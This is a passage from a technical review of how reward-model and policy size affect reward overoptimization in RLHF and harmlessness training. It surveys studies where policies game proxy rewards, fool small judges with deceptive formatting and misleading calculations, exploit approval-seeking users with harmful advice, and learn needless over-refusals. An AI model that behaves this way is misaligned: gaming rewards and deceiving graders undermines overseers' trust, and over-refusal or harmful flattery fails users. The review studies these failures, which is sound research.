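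That comparison is weaker than it looks because the large policy's result comes from a single run, and the judge in that run was also the gold standard for the reward model. The two policies were also optimized against reward models with different errors, because the small policy's preference labels came from a different gold model.

### Where more capable agents did worse

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt reported the best-known opposing evidence in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They built four reinforcement learning environments without language models: traffic control, a simulated response to COVID-19, blood glucose management and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards across these environments and compared proxy reward with true reward as they varied the agents' capability. To vary capability, they changed the number of parameters by two to four orders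 of magnitude and, in other runs, the training time, the precision of the agent's actions and the noise in its observations.

With five of the nine proxies, more capable agents earned a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward. In four of those cases, true reward fell suddenly because the agent switched to a different kind of behavior once its capability passed a threshold. The researchers call this a phase transition.

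In the traffic environment, for example, an agent controls a car merging onto a highway. The true goal is a short average commute, but the proxy rewards high average speed. Small networks let the car merge, while larger ones stop it on the ramp because merging slows the other cars. Suppose all eleven cars would travel at 25 metres per second after the merge, but the other ten could travel at 30 if the agent's car stayed on the ramp. Stopping the car would then raise the average speed to 27.3 metres per second, even though its driver would never finish the commute.

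In the COVID-19 environment, the harmful proxy left out the political cost of restrictions. In the blood glucose environment, the proxy measured health risk, while the true objective was financial cost. Riverraid produced no reward hacking, so a flawed reward and a more capable agent were not enough by themselves to cause it.

The conflict with OpenAI's result may be smaller than it seems. Pan and colleagues compared networks that could find an exploit with networks that could not. OpenAI's policies were both fluent language models, and either could probably write the confident, irrelevant sentences that a 12-million-parameter reward model scores too highly. If both policies can already find the same exploits, making one larger may not change much. If this is right, policy size matters most near the size at which a policy can first find an exploit, and a fivefold range of sizes could easily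 miss it.

The rewards were also flawed in different ways. Pan and colleagues deliberately put mistakes in their reward formulas, such as using speed in place of commute time, and an agent can gain reward by exploiting such a mistake at any stage of training. A learned reward model fails mainly on replies unlike those it was trained on. Harmlessness training can have both problems, since Anthropic's early comparisons rewarded evasive refusals from the start.

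*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) also found a threshold in a coding experiment. Visible hacking appeared only in models that, when questioned directly, showed some understanding of how their evaluator worked. The hacking score was 0.48 for a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.65 for a 14-billion-parameter model, while the measure of understanding rose from 0.62 to 0.78. These figures come from one environment, but they are what one would expect if a policy must be capable enough to work out an exploit before using it.

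### When the policy is also the reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* is sometimes cited as evidence that larger policies overoptimize less. The paper covers Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, trained on 92,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. The experiments used three direct alignment methods, each at seven strengths of the KL constraint, and GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

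Under the same constraints, the 1-billion-parameter model moved much further in KL distance than the larger models. It also performed worse and showed signs of overoptimization almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to overoptimization and showed little or none under one method, IPO.

The policy doubles as the reward model in these methods, and the Bayesian formula above shows how. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

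$$r(y) = \lambda \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \text{constant}$$

The constant is the same for all replies to a prompt, so it cancels when replies are compared. Any trained policy therefore implies a reward model. If a reply has become ten times more likely and λ is 0.1, its implied reward is 0.23 points higher than that of a reply whose probability hasn't changed. Direct alignment trains the policy on the usual loss for comparisons, using this implied reward.

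Each policy, at 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, thus had a reward model of its own size, so the result has the same ambiguity as Anthropic's matched series.

Another measurement suggests that the implied reward improved with model size. A reply's length alone predicted its implied reward much better in the smallest model than in the two larger ones. The researchers suspect that a network with little capacity relies on simple features, which then lead to errors on unfamiliar replies. A larger reward model should reduce this kind of fault, though here the same network also writes the summaries.

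The accuracy results complicate that account. For two of the three methods, the implied reward model's accuracy on comparisons had little or no relation to the policy's win rate. IPO showed a weak positive relation, but it came entirely from differences between model sizes, and among models of the same size, higher accuracy did not go with a better policy. Larger models evidently had some advantage that the accuracy test did not capture, which may simply have been that they wrote better.

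### Size and harmful advice

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) measured harmful behavior directly. They trained 11 chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters against the same judge, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that predicted how satisfied a simulated user would be with each reply. Half of the users wanted approval for something bad for them, such as an aspiring fashion model who asks whether to start smoking to stay thin. The other half gave feedback closer to their real interests.

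A different language model rated the harm in each reply from 1 to 10. For each policy, the researchers found the largest gap during training between the harm ratings for replies to approval-seeking users and to other users. They then calculated the rank correlation between this gap and policy size. The correlation is 1 if larger policies always have larger gaps and −1 if they always have smaller ones.

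| Environment | Harmful behavior | Correlation with model size |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy Talk, with a life-coach chatbot | Encouraging an existing problem, such as drug use | −0.84 |
| Action Advice, with a general assistant | Encouraging a harmful first step, such as smoking | +0.81 |
| Political questions | Echoing the user's politics | +0.72 |

In Therapy Talk, larger models tended to find harmless ways to score well with the judge, such as asking the user a question. Replies that gave harmful advice could also score well.

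To find out why the trend reversed in Action Advice, Eshuijs and colleagues made that environment more like Therapy Talk one step at a time. Telling the chatbot that it was a therapist was enough to remove the positive correlation. Describing the user's vulnerability openly had a small and unreliable effect. The correlation came close to the Therapy Talk result only after they also removed differences in writing style between the two groups of users. They infer that larger models respond better to open warnings and are also better at noticing when a user wants to hear "yes".

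The measure exaggerates the second effect. A small model that encouraged every user to smoke would have a gap of zero, because it would treat both groups alike. Part of the positive correlation may therefore reflect larger models' ability to tell users apart, rather than more total harm.

Size alone did not protect models in Therapy Talk from learning to exploit users. Two 7-billion-parameter base models with no prior chat or safety training exploited users about as much as the smallest chat models did, while 7-billion-parameter chat models showed little or no exploitation. Training can only reinforce replies that the policy writes, and safety training makes harmful replies so rare that they are seldom reinforced.

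This gives less protection in longer runs. Each policy here wrote about 3,000 replies during training. If a harmful strategy appears once in 10,000 replies, a run of this length has a 26% chance of containing it at least once, while a run with 500,000 replies would contain it about 50 times. A delay in finding such a strategy may explain why the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model showed no increase in exploitation for the first half of training, then overtook two smaller models from the same family. Sampling replies before training did not reliably predict which models would learn to exploit the reward model.

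These results concern user satisfaction, not a reward model trained for harmlessness, and the 11 models come from several families with different safety training. Still, they show that larger policies can exploit their reward less in one setting but not in a very similar one.

### Less hacking, but not none

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, larger policies did hack less under a fixed reward, and the main exploit was over-refusal. The researchers trained four sizes of Qwen3-VL, a family of models that process images and text, to decide whether to answer or refuse requests about images. They computed rewards with the two rules already described, the flawed one that gives refusals too much reward and the one that also compares replies with a reference answer. A 235-billion-parameter model then judged which replies were reward hacking and whether each was better or worse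 than the policy's reply before reinforcement learning.

| Policy size | Hacking, flawed rule | Hacking, rule with reference answers | Replies made worse, rule with reference answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6% | 25.5% | 40.0% |
| 4B | 33.2% | 16.6% | 35.3% |
| 8B | 19.1% | 14.5% | 41.7% |
| 32B | 18.3% | 11.9% | 26.4% |

The best combination still had a hacking rate of 11.9%, which rose to 15.8% when the data included ambiguous requests. Under the flawed rule, most of the improvement came by the time the policy reached 8 billion parameters, and a policy four times larger improved by less than one more point.

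A larger policy did not make up for a flawed rule. The 32-billion-parameter policy trained with the flawed rule hacked less often than the 2-billion-parameter policy trained with the better one (18.3% against 25.5%), but training made 54.9% of its replies worse, compared with 40.0% of the smaller policy's. Part of this difference may arise because each policy is compared with its own earlier replies, and a stronger policy's earlier replies have more room to get worse. Even so, at every size the flawed rule did harm and the better rule improved replies on average.

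The benefit of a larger policy also depended on the training algorithm. In a stress test, the researchers gave 5 points for one exact refusal sentence and took away a point for anything else. As policies grew from 2 to 8 billion parameters, the hacking rate stayed at 67–68% with the RLOO algorithm but fell from 67.2% to 45.5% with DAPO.

Given such mixed results, the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) does not infer any general effect of scale from hacking rates in different models. Models of different sizes usually also differ in training, prompting and tasks. The survey's most striking comparison concerns training rather than size. On one test of tool use, DeepSeek-V3 exploited the scoring 0.6% of the time, while R1-Zero, a version of it with further reinforcement learning, did so 13.9% of the time. Canale similarly lists findings that reward hacking gets worse, gets better or barely changes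 with scale, and notes that most such comparisons cover only two to five sizes.

### If policies outgrow their reward models

OpenAI trained two policies against a 12-million-parameter reward model, one 100 times its size and the other 500 times. Both overoptimized by nearly the same amount, so a reward model does not fail merely because the policy is much larger.

OpenAI's runs suggest that an unchanged reward model becomes less useful as policies improve. According to the small-change formula behind the square-root law, the true gain shrinks if a better policy writes fewer bad replies for the reward model to reject, or if the remaining differences are too subtle for a small network to judge. On this reasoning, a larger reward model would help by guiding the policy better at the same distance, even if the peak stayed where it was.

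For harmlessness, a developer can't count on a larger policy starting out more harmless. In Anthropic's red-teaming study, the larger starting models for RLHF were no more harmless than the smaller ones. Eshuijs and colleagues' results also suggest this, since their 7-billion-parameter base models had almost no protection without safety training.

The more serious danger is an exploit that only a more capable policy can find. A small policy can show where to stop a larger one only if both find the same faults. OpenAI's matching peaks would encourage a developer to save compute by finding the KL distance at which a small policy's true score peaks and stopping the large policy there. This would have failed in the traffic environment, where the small networks merged normally and nothing in their behavior indicated what the larger ones would do. A developer who reuses a reward model for a larger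 policy has to repeat the search for exploits with that policy.

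## Larger reward models and graders in later training runs

Anthropic and OpenAI ran their size experiments in 2022, with reward models that gave each reply a single score. Many developers now have a general language model grade the replies, because they can change its instructions without collecting new comparisons. OpenAI came closest to directly testing the effect of size in harmlessness training with one such system, in which it varied the grader's size and measured unsafe replies and needless refusals separately.

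### A reward made from yes-or-no questions

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, began with an ordinary reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons. It had seen no unsafe requests, and when the right response was a refusal, it scored a perfect refusal about the same as the forbidden content. The researchers added a second score to supply the missing preference:

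1. They wrote rules for which requests the policy should answer, which it should refuse briefly, and which it should decline with sympathy, such as requests for methods of self-harm.
2. They broke good and bad replies down into 21 *propositions*, which are statements that are either true or false of a reply. Examples are that it contains a short apology, criticises the user, or includes disallowed content.
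3. A language model, the *grader*, read each reply and answered yes or no to each proposition. The researchers used the probabilities it gave to the words "yes" and "no", so each proposition produced a number between 0 and 1.
4. They multiplied each number by a weight and added the results to the helpfulness score.

The total reward is therefore

$$R_{total} = R_{helpful} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

where φᵢ is the probability that proposition i is true and wᵢ is its weight. Five further features combine the propositions into overall classes, such as "ideal" or "disallowed". No type of request needed more than 23 features in all.

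To set the weights, the team generated four replies of known quality to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that the policy should refuse, these might be a perfect refusal, two flawed refusals and a reply with the forbidden content. The loss for each pair was

$$L = \max\bigl(0,\; 1 + R_{total}(\text{worse}) - R_{total}(\text{better})\bigr)$$

The loss is zero once the better reply scores at least one point higher than the worse one. If a perfect refusal scores 2.0 and a preachy one 1.6, the loss is 0.6, and fitting might lower the weight on criticising the user. With so few weights, fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. The researchers labelled only 518 replies by hand and used them to improve the grader's instructions.

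In a blind evaluation by team members, the largest policy trained this way avoided unsafe content in 97.3% of replies and answered 97.0% of acceptable requests. A policy trained on human safety comparisons avoided unsafe content in 100% of replies but answered only 84.7% of acceptable requests.

An earlier version of that second policy had refused every acceptable request in the evaluation set. Only a third of the human data for acceptable requests included a refusal marked as a bad reply, so the reward model's training data favored refusals three times as often as it marked them down. As a result, the reward model scored needless refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. The team's main runs used reward models comparable in size to GPT-4, and if this one was as large, its size did not compensate for the imbalance. Adding a refusal as a bad example for every acceptable request corrected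 the worst of the problem.

### What a larger grader changed

Mu and colleagues then tried graders of four sizes while keeping the policy, the helpfulness reward model and the prompts the same. They describe size by training compute instead of parameter count. In the table, a ranking error means the fitted reward ranked a flawed reply above the ideal one.

| Grader | Training compute, relative to the largest | Propositions judged correctly | Ranking errors, requests to refuse briefly | Ranking errors, acceptable requests |
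|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra small | 0.001% | 43.8% | 5.2% | 32.7% |
| Small | 0.1% | 68.1% | 0.9% | 17.3% |
| Medium | 0.5% | 74.8% | 0.6% | 5.4% |
| Large | 100% | 93.6% | 0.3% | 1.5% |

The researchers trained a medium-sized policy with PPO against each version of the reward. The share of unsafe replies was about the same with every grader, while over-refusals fell as grader size increased. These results appear only in a graph.

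The ranking errors fit that pattern. On requests that should be refused, even the smallest grader produced a reward that ranked replies correctly about 95% of the time, so a better grader could improve little. On acceptable requests, it ranked a flawed reply first in almost a third of comparisons, and some of those flawed replies would have been refusals.

A grader can do worse than a coin toss on the propositions and still support a fairly accurate ranking, because the reward uses the grader's probabilities, not its yes-or-no answers. For 14 of the 21 propositions, the accuracies of the two smallest graders add up to within about two points of 100%, which would happen if one answered yes to nearly every reply and the other answered no. But a grader that answers yes every time, with 90% confidence for a bomb recipe and 70% for a refusal, still assigns them different probabilities. The fitted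 weights can use that difference, and the helpfulness score also contributes to the ranking.

Refusal style was good with the smallest grader, worse with the middle-sized ones, and good again with the largest. Mu and colleagues suggest that small graders mostly encourage refusal, so the policy learns to refuse well, while middle-sized ones reduce refusals without recognising good style. Errors on propositions that matter for a good brief refusal may also have contributed. The medium grader was right only 10% of the time about whether a refusal contained extra material, and 29% of the time about whether the reply said the model could not comply.

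Better recognition of harmful requests probably doesn't explain the drop in over-refusals. Each training prompt was automatically labeled with the kind of response it called for, and this label determined which rules applied. The grader mainly described the reply. In Anthropic's accuracy tests, by contrast, the reward model had to assess both the request and the reply.

The experiment measured how policies behaved after training as well as grading accuracy, but it did not measure overoptimization. The team averaged five checkpoints near the end of each run and did not report KL distance or a peak for the different graders. A policy trained with a small grader may therefore have over-refused from early on, or it may have improved first and then declined. The first seems more likely, because a reward that misranks a third of comparisons is a poor guide from the start. In that case, the larger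 grader's advantage would be a gain at the same KL distance.

The comparison is limited in two other ways. The medium policy had already trained on ideal replies before reinforcement learning, and about 90% of its replies were free of unsafe content. PPO with the largest grader raised this to 94.5%, so the choice of grader could make little difference to safety. (Two column headings in the appendix table with these figures appear to be swapped, judging by the main text.) The largest grader also evaluated every policy, including the one it had trained, so its errors could have inflated that policy's scores. Human evaluators did not check the runs with smaller graders.

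In a separate test, the team set the weights by hand and then made them ten times larger. Unsafe replies fell from 3.8% to 1.4%. Over-refusals rose from about 10% to 12%, which was within the margin of error. With fitted weights, the policy over-refused 6.3% of the time, so the relative weights of the scores mattered as well as the grader that produced them.

### Safety judges and the harm they miss

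A grader can also fail by rating harmful replies as safe. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) looked for this failure while training an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy for 300 steps. Their main judge was Jev, a commercial model that returns only the probability p that a reply is harmful, and the reward for harmful prompts was 1 − p. With a helpfulness term added for other prompts, the success rate of attacks from HarmBench, a standard safety test, fell from 28.7% to at most 3.3% on Llama.

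Before training, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 replies that people had labelled harmful, and confidently flagged no harmless ones. All its confident errors were therefore of a kind that a policy could exploit.

Lee and colleagues tracked both how much harm Jev confidently passed and what share of all remaining harm this was. Suppose a policy gives 100 harmful replies in 1,000 early in training, and Jev confidently passes 10 of them. Later the policy gives only 10 harmful replies in 1,000, and Jev confidently passes 5. The amount has halved, but the share has risen from 10% to 50%. In the experiment, harm was measured by a separate safety model used only for that purpose. The amount fell in all 11 runs that used Jev's probability as the reward, clearly in seven of them. The share rose in most runs because training removed the harm that Jev could detect faster than the harm it missed.

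The outcome changed when the researchers kept the judge the same size and changed only the form of the reward, giving full reward to any reply with p below 0.5 and none to the rest. In both Llama runs with this rule, Jev confidently passed more harm. One likely reason is that a reply at 0.45 earns the same reward as a reply at 0.05, so the policy gets no extra reward for becoming clearly safe.

The team tested whether stronger judges would catch harmful replies that Jev had missed, but did not train policies against judges of different sizes. Human annotators found ten harmful replies from late in training that Jev had confidently passed. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini caught none of them, and even frontier models caught at most one. The sample is small, and the replies were hard cases by construction because they had survived training against Jev. Training against a frontier judge from the start might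 have produced a different policy.

Still, judges seem to make many of the same mistakes. Two open safety classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, confidently missed 15 and 16 of Jev's original 30 errors. If Llama Guard 3's mistakes were independent of Jev's, it would have missed about three. Sending only uncertain cases to a larger judge is a common way to save money, but it leaves confident errors uncorrected because the larger judge never receives them. Together with OpenAI's grader comparison, these results suggest that a larger grader is more likely to reduce needless refusals than to find the harmful replies a smaller one confidently passes.

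### Reward models from 7 to 72 billion parameters

The clearest recent comparison of conventional reward models comes from Nvidia. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*, trained reward models of four sizes from the Qwen2.5 family, using 82,000 preference pairs and the standard comparison loss. Their accuracy on RewardBench rose with size:

| Reward model | RewardBench, overall | RewardBench, safety |
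|---|---|---|
| 7B | 92.0% | 90.5% |
| 14B | 93.2% | 91.6% |
| 32B | 93.6% | 91.8% |
| 72B | 95.2% | 93.9% |

The team then trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy against each of these reward models, using the same training recipe. The main test was ArenaHard, in which a language model judges answers to difficult user requests. Because such judges tend to favour long and heavily formatted answers, the team also calculated scores with *style control*, which statistically adjusts for those features.

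The policy trained against the 72-billion-parameter reward model had the best style-controlled ArenaHard score. The policy trained against the 7-billion-parameter model raised its reward by writing longer replies, and its ArenaHard score dropped substantially after controlling for style. Reply length stayed much more stable with the largest reward model. Wang and colleagues interpret the small model's result as reward hacking, and the length curves support this interpretation. The policy trained against the largest reward model also scored about 3% higher on a mathematics competition test, while scores on code differed by no more than 1%.

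A low RewardBench score usually meant a poor policy after training, but the highest-scoring reward model did not necessarily train the best one. The researchers suggest that scores above 90% do little to distinguish reward models, and that susceptibility to exploits matters more at that point. The choice of base model could also matter more than size. A 14-billion-parameter reward model built on the newer Qwen3, with its reasoning mode off, scored 91.7%, slightly below the 7-billion-parameter model built on Qwen2.5.

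Training against the 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to collapse early. The team prolonged it with a KL penalty, a different way of averaging the loss, and limits on extreme rewards:

| Training with the 7B reward model | Step of the best checkpoint | ArenaHard | ArenaHard with style control |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | 350 | 46.6 | 43.1 |
| KL penalty and changed averaging | 550 | 48.7 | 46.6 |
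| All three measures | 950 | 50.8 | 45.8 |

The last measure allowed 400 more steps and raised the ordinary score by two points, but the style-controlled score fell slightly. The longer run seems to have improved style more than substance, so the length of a stable run is a poor indicator of how much useful optimization a reward model allows.

With the 72-billion-parameter reward model, training was stable without these measures. The best checkpoints came at step 500 with them and step 600 without them, and their scores were almost the same. Those runs used a different 8-billion-parameter policy, so their steps and scores can't be compared directly with those in the table. These results don't show that the large reward model helped by making a longer run worthwhile. It could just as well have helped by giving better guidance over a similar KL distance, and the team didn't report the KL distances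 needed to tell which explanation is right.

This comparison also provides little evidence about harmlessness. The training data included some prompts meant to improve harmlessness, but the researchers tested the resulting policies on general requests, mathematics and code. The only safety figures are the RewardBench scores, which involve no optimization.

### Judges that write a verdict

Small language models that judge answers by writing a verdict can be easy to fool. *RLSR* (2025) describes policies that quickly learned to get wrong answers past such judges with deceptive formatting and misleading calculations, while GPT-4o resisted the same tricks. The tasks involved formal reasoning, where a judge can check an answer more easily than it can decide whether advice is harmful. GPT-4o also differed from the small judges in many ways besides size.

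The story-writing experiment by Raychev and colleagues varied judge size within one model family. In a curve fitted to all 16 of its main configurations, doubling the judge's size was associated with a gain of about 136 Elo points when the judge gave only a verdict, and 116 when it reasoned first. Both figures are averages over few runs.

Policies still exploited judges that reasoned before giving a verdict. Between steps 320 and 460 of one run, a policy's rating from its own 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. Across eight matched pairs of runs, policies trained with reasoning judges lost an average of 130 Elo points between their peak and the end of training, compared with 60 for those trained with verdict-only judges. More training of the judge could also produce a worse policy. A reasoning judge that agreed with the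 gold labels 79.2% of the time trained a better policy than a later version that agreed 82.3% of the time.

Larger policies also peaked sooner against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter policy around step 320, while the two smallest were still near their best at the end of training. OpenAI's two policies had peaked at almost the same KL distance. Steps and KL distance are different measures, but the result with the reasoning judge suggests that policy size may sometimes affect when exploitation begins.

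*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a nearly opposite result for reasoning judges. Policies trained with non-reasoning judges overoptimized, while those trained with reasoning judges earned very high scores from a gold judge. The policies with high scores may still have been exploiting errors that the reasoning judges shared with the gold judge.

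The choice of gold judge may explain part of the disagreement. Raychev and colleagues used a verdict-only gold judge, which could have favoured policies trained with verdict-only judges. When a different judge, with 235 billion parameters, compared 80 pairs of stories, those policies won 42, close to an even split.

Neither experiment tested safety, and work on image and video generation is even less related to harmlessness training. *RewardDance* (2025) presents larger reward models for these tasks as harder to hack because rewards varied more widely during training. Wide variation may mean that the policy is still exploring instead of repeating one exploit, but this evidence is indirect because the rewards come from the same reward model that might be getting hacked.

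For video, *SoliReward* (2025) found that most of the benefit of a larger reward model came from going from 1 to 8 billion parameters. At 14 billion, the gap between the model's scores for good and bad videos narrowed on unfamiliar material. The paper attributes this to possible overfitting, which would make the model less reliable on the unfamiliar outputs that a policy produces as it trains.

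## Whether size itself is the cause

In most of these experiments, the larger reward models also predicted preferences more accurately, so they may have resisted exploitation because of their size or because of their accuracy. A developer could also improve accuracy in other ways, such as by collecting more comparisons. The reward model needs to be accurate on the replies a policy writes after training has changed it, and a small model might reach that accuracy with the right data.

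### More comparisons for the same reward model

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of training data as well as the size of the reward model. In one set of runs, they trained 12-million-parameter reward models on different numbers of gold-labelled comparisons, then optimized a policy against each. More comparisons led to higher gold scores and less overoptimization. The coefficients α and β, which roughly describe how well the reward model guides the policy early on and how fast that guidance worsens, changed less regularly with data than with size.

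For best-of-n, the team tried every combination of reward model size and data size. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Above that threshold they all improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. A large network therefore made better use of plentiful data but could not make up for having almost none. (The shared threshold contradicts other findings inside OpenAI, so Gao and colleagues think it may be peculiar to this setup.)

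A small dataset also means few training steps, so these reward models might have trained too briefly. To check, the researchers tested four passes through 2,000 comparisons against a single pass through 8,000. A reward model that guesses, giving both responses in each comparison equal odds, has a loss of 0.693.

| Training data | Loss on held-out comparisons |
|---|---|
| 2,000 comparisons, used once | 0.686 |
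| 2,000 comparisons, used four times | 0.684 |
| 8,000 comparisons, used once | 0.655 |

Reusing the same comparisons did not change the gold score after optimization, while the 8,000 different comparisons raised it substantially.

At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues fitted a formula to the accuracy of reward models with P parameters, trained on D helpfulness comparisons:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 0.72 + 0.007\,\log\frac{P}{10^{11}} + 0.015\,\log\frac{D}{8\times10^{4}}$$

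Ten times as much data raises accuracy about twice as much as ten times as many parameters (3.5 versus 1.6 percentage points, if the logarithms are natural). Because both effects are logarithmic, matching the gain from ten times the data would take about 140 times the parameters. By the same formula, a 13-million-parameter reward model would need about 48 times as much data to match the accuracy of one with 52 billion parameters.

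That last figure extrapolates the fit well beyond its data. The team estimated the effect of dataset size from how accuracy rose during a single pass through the comparisons, rather than training a separate reward model for each size. The formula also covers only helpfulness, because accuracy scaled less predictably once the researchers mixed in red-teaming comparisons. On a third dataset, of comparisons between summaries, the trend changed abruptly somewhere between 200 million and 13 billion parameters. No comparable formula exists for harmlessness, so the exchange rate between model size and data is unknown there.

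### Whether equal loss means equal robustness

Gao and colleagues proposed a direct test of whether size itself matters. They hypothesised that two reward models with the same validation loss (loss on held-out comparisons) are equally robust to optimization, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on. If so, a large reward model trained on few comparisons and a small one trained on many could be interchangeable.

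The researchers plotted validation loss against the gold score that best-of-n reached at n = 1,000, for reward models of many sizes, trained on different amounts of data. They call the results weak evidence for the hypothesis.

This test measures the gold score at one fixed distance, about 5.9 nats by the usual formula, so it supports the idea that accuracy determines the gain at a given distance. Two reward models could have equal gold scores at that distance and still peak at different points. The plot also does not cover PPO, which moves a policy much further.

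In other experiments, accuracy scores failed to predict training results. The reasoning judges, for example, agreed more often with a gold judge but usually trained worse policies. This is compatible with OpenAI's finding. OpenAI's reward models shared an architecture, a training method and a source of labels, and differed only in size and data. Loss may rank reward models well within such a family but poorly across families, where models with the same loss can make quite different mistakes.

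The held-out comparisons also came from a policy that had not yet been optimized against these reward models. Two reward models with equal loss on those replies may have different losses on the strange replies that heavy optimization produces, because the larger one might extrapolate better. This possible advantage is the best remaining argument that size itself is a cause, and the OpenAI plot is too coarse to rule it out.

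### A ceiling set by the comparisons

The limit that Aouad and colleagues proved in 2026 approaches the question from the data side. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the highest possible true gain grows, up to constants, as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

The proof assumes that rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, that a reply suits a given prompt with probability p, and that the starting policy chooses among suitable replies regardless of their rewards.

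The first half of the proof limits what a policy can gain by moving K nats. If R is the reward of the chosen reply, μ is the average reward and Δ is the expected gain, a standard inequality for KL distance gives, for any positive number t,

$$t\,\Delta \;\le\; K + \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[e^{\,t(R-\mu)}\right] \;\le\; K + \tfrac{1}{2}t^2\sigma^2$$

Dividing by t gives an upper bound of K/t + tσ²/2. The bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K), so the same square-root law holds for a policy with perfect information about rewards.

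The second half limits what the comparisons can contribute. M comparisons involve at most 2M different replies. Because rewards are independent, the comparisons contain no information about any other reply, and choosing one of those gains nothing on average. The best policy can do no better than pick the highest-reward reply among the compared ones that suit the prompt, and on average at most 2pM of them do. The best of N normal draws exceeds the average by at most σ√(2 log N) in expectation. Allowing for the option of an average reply, the combined ceiling is

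$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Suppose p is 0.01, so that one compared reply in a hundred suits a given prompt, and K is large enough not to matter.

| Comparisons (M) | KL distance beyond which the ceiling is flat | Highest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5.3 nats | 3.26σ |
| 100,000 | 7.6 nats | 3.90σ |
| 1,000,000 | 9.9 nats | 4.45σ |

The first tenfold increase in data raises the ceiling by 0.64σ and the second by 0.55σ. For a policy that moves only two nats, the ceiling is 2σ in all three rows because the distance limits it. A developer should therefore increase the KL budget with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, because a smaller budget leaves some of the benefit of the data unused and a larger one risks overoptimization.

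The proof applies no matter how a developer turns the comparisons into a reward model. Under the paper's assumptions, a larger reward model can bring the policy closer to the ceiling, but even an enormous one cannot bring it above the ceiling.

There may be plenty of room for that. With 2,000 comparisons and the same p, the upper limit is already 2.7σ, yet OpenAI's reward models gained very little from datasets smaller than this. The paper proves that a suitable set of comparisons can achieve the same rate of growth. The construction compares every pair among about √(2M) replies, which gives their full ranking. With p = 0.01, though, this guarantee applies only with at least 80,000 comparisons. The table shows upper limits, and an actual policy may end far below them.

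### Where a larger model could escape the ceiling

Real reward models generalise between similar replies, so the assumption of independent rewards doesn't hold for them. A preference for calm refusals over preachy ones, learned from conversations about bank robbery, can also apply to conversations about poison.

One way to put generalisation back is through p, which Aouad and colleagues describe in a footnote as a stylised measure of how well preference data generalises across prompts. The ceiling depends on p and M only through their product, so raising p from 0.01 to 0.1 has the same effect as collecting ten times as many comparisons. If a larger network generalises each comparison to ten times as many prompts, its ceiling with 10,000 comparisons rises from 3.26σ to 3.90σ.

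On this reading, size substitutes for data, much as it does in Anthropic's accuracy formula. This reinterprets the theorem, in which p describes prompts and replies rather than the network. But it suggests that better generalisation would also bring diminishing returns. Even at p = 1, where every compared reply is relevant to every prompt, 10,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 4.45σ.

Pretraining could help more than that, because a network already trained on many discussions of dangerous requests may rank refusals sensibly after very little further training. Only the KL limit of σ√(2K) would then still apply.

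### Tests with reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted growth with the 70-billion-parameter gold model and three sizes of Qwen3 proxy. They took 1,000 prompts from Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and sampled 600 replies to each from a 4-billion-parameter policy, which gave up to 300,000 comparisons. They then used each proxy to select replies to 128 new prompts, with 8,192 candidates per prompt, and recorded the highest average gold score of the selected replies at any amount of optimization.

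Besides best-of-n, they reweighted the policy's replies by the exponential of the proxy score, which approximates the best possible result of training with a KL penalty. The table shows how much of the variation in the reweighting results each formula explains, where 1 is a perfect fit. To make the labels noisy, they picked the preferred reply at random, with probabilities that depended on the gold model's scores. This changed about a third of the labels.

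| Proxy and labels | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, exact | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.795 | 0.564 |
| 0.6B, noisy | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 | 0.527 |
| 1.7B, noisy | 0.953 | 0.948 | 0.734 | 0.502 |
| 4B, exact | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

Returns to data clearly diminish at every size. The evidence for the square root of log M in particular is weaker, because that form fits barely better than log M, and slightly worse with the smallest proxy and noisy labels. The difference was statistically significant for the two larger proxies with exact labels, but not for the smallest.

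The fits also let the height and slope of each curve vary freely, so they test its shape but reveal little about the ceiling's level. To show what size adds, the paper would need to estimate how much higher a 4-billion-parameter proxy's peak is than a 0.6-billion-parameter one's with the same data, and it doesn't. The last two columns give an indirect hint, because the formulas that keep rising steeply fit the larger proxies worse. This suggests that larger proxies got more of their gain from the first comparisons and less from later ones, as one would expect if size mostly helps when data are scarce.

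Dataset size is confounded with prompt variety and the number of training updates. The researchers enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, always with 300 comparisons per prompt, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. The variety of prompts may matter more than the number of comparisons. Training made one pass through the data, with 600 comparisons per update, so the smallest dataset allowed one update and the largest 500. OpenAI's check with repeated data suggests that extra updates alone add little, but it covered only a narrow range of dataset sizes.

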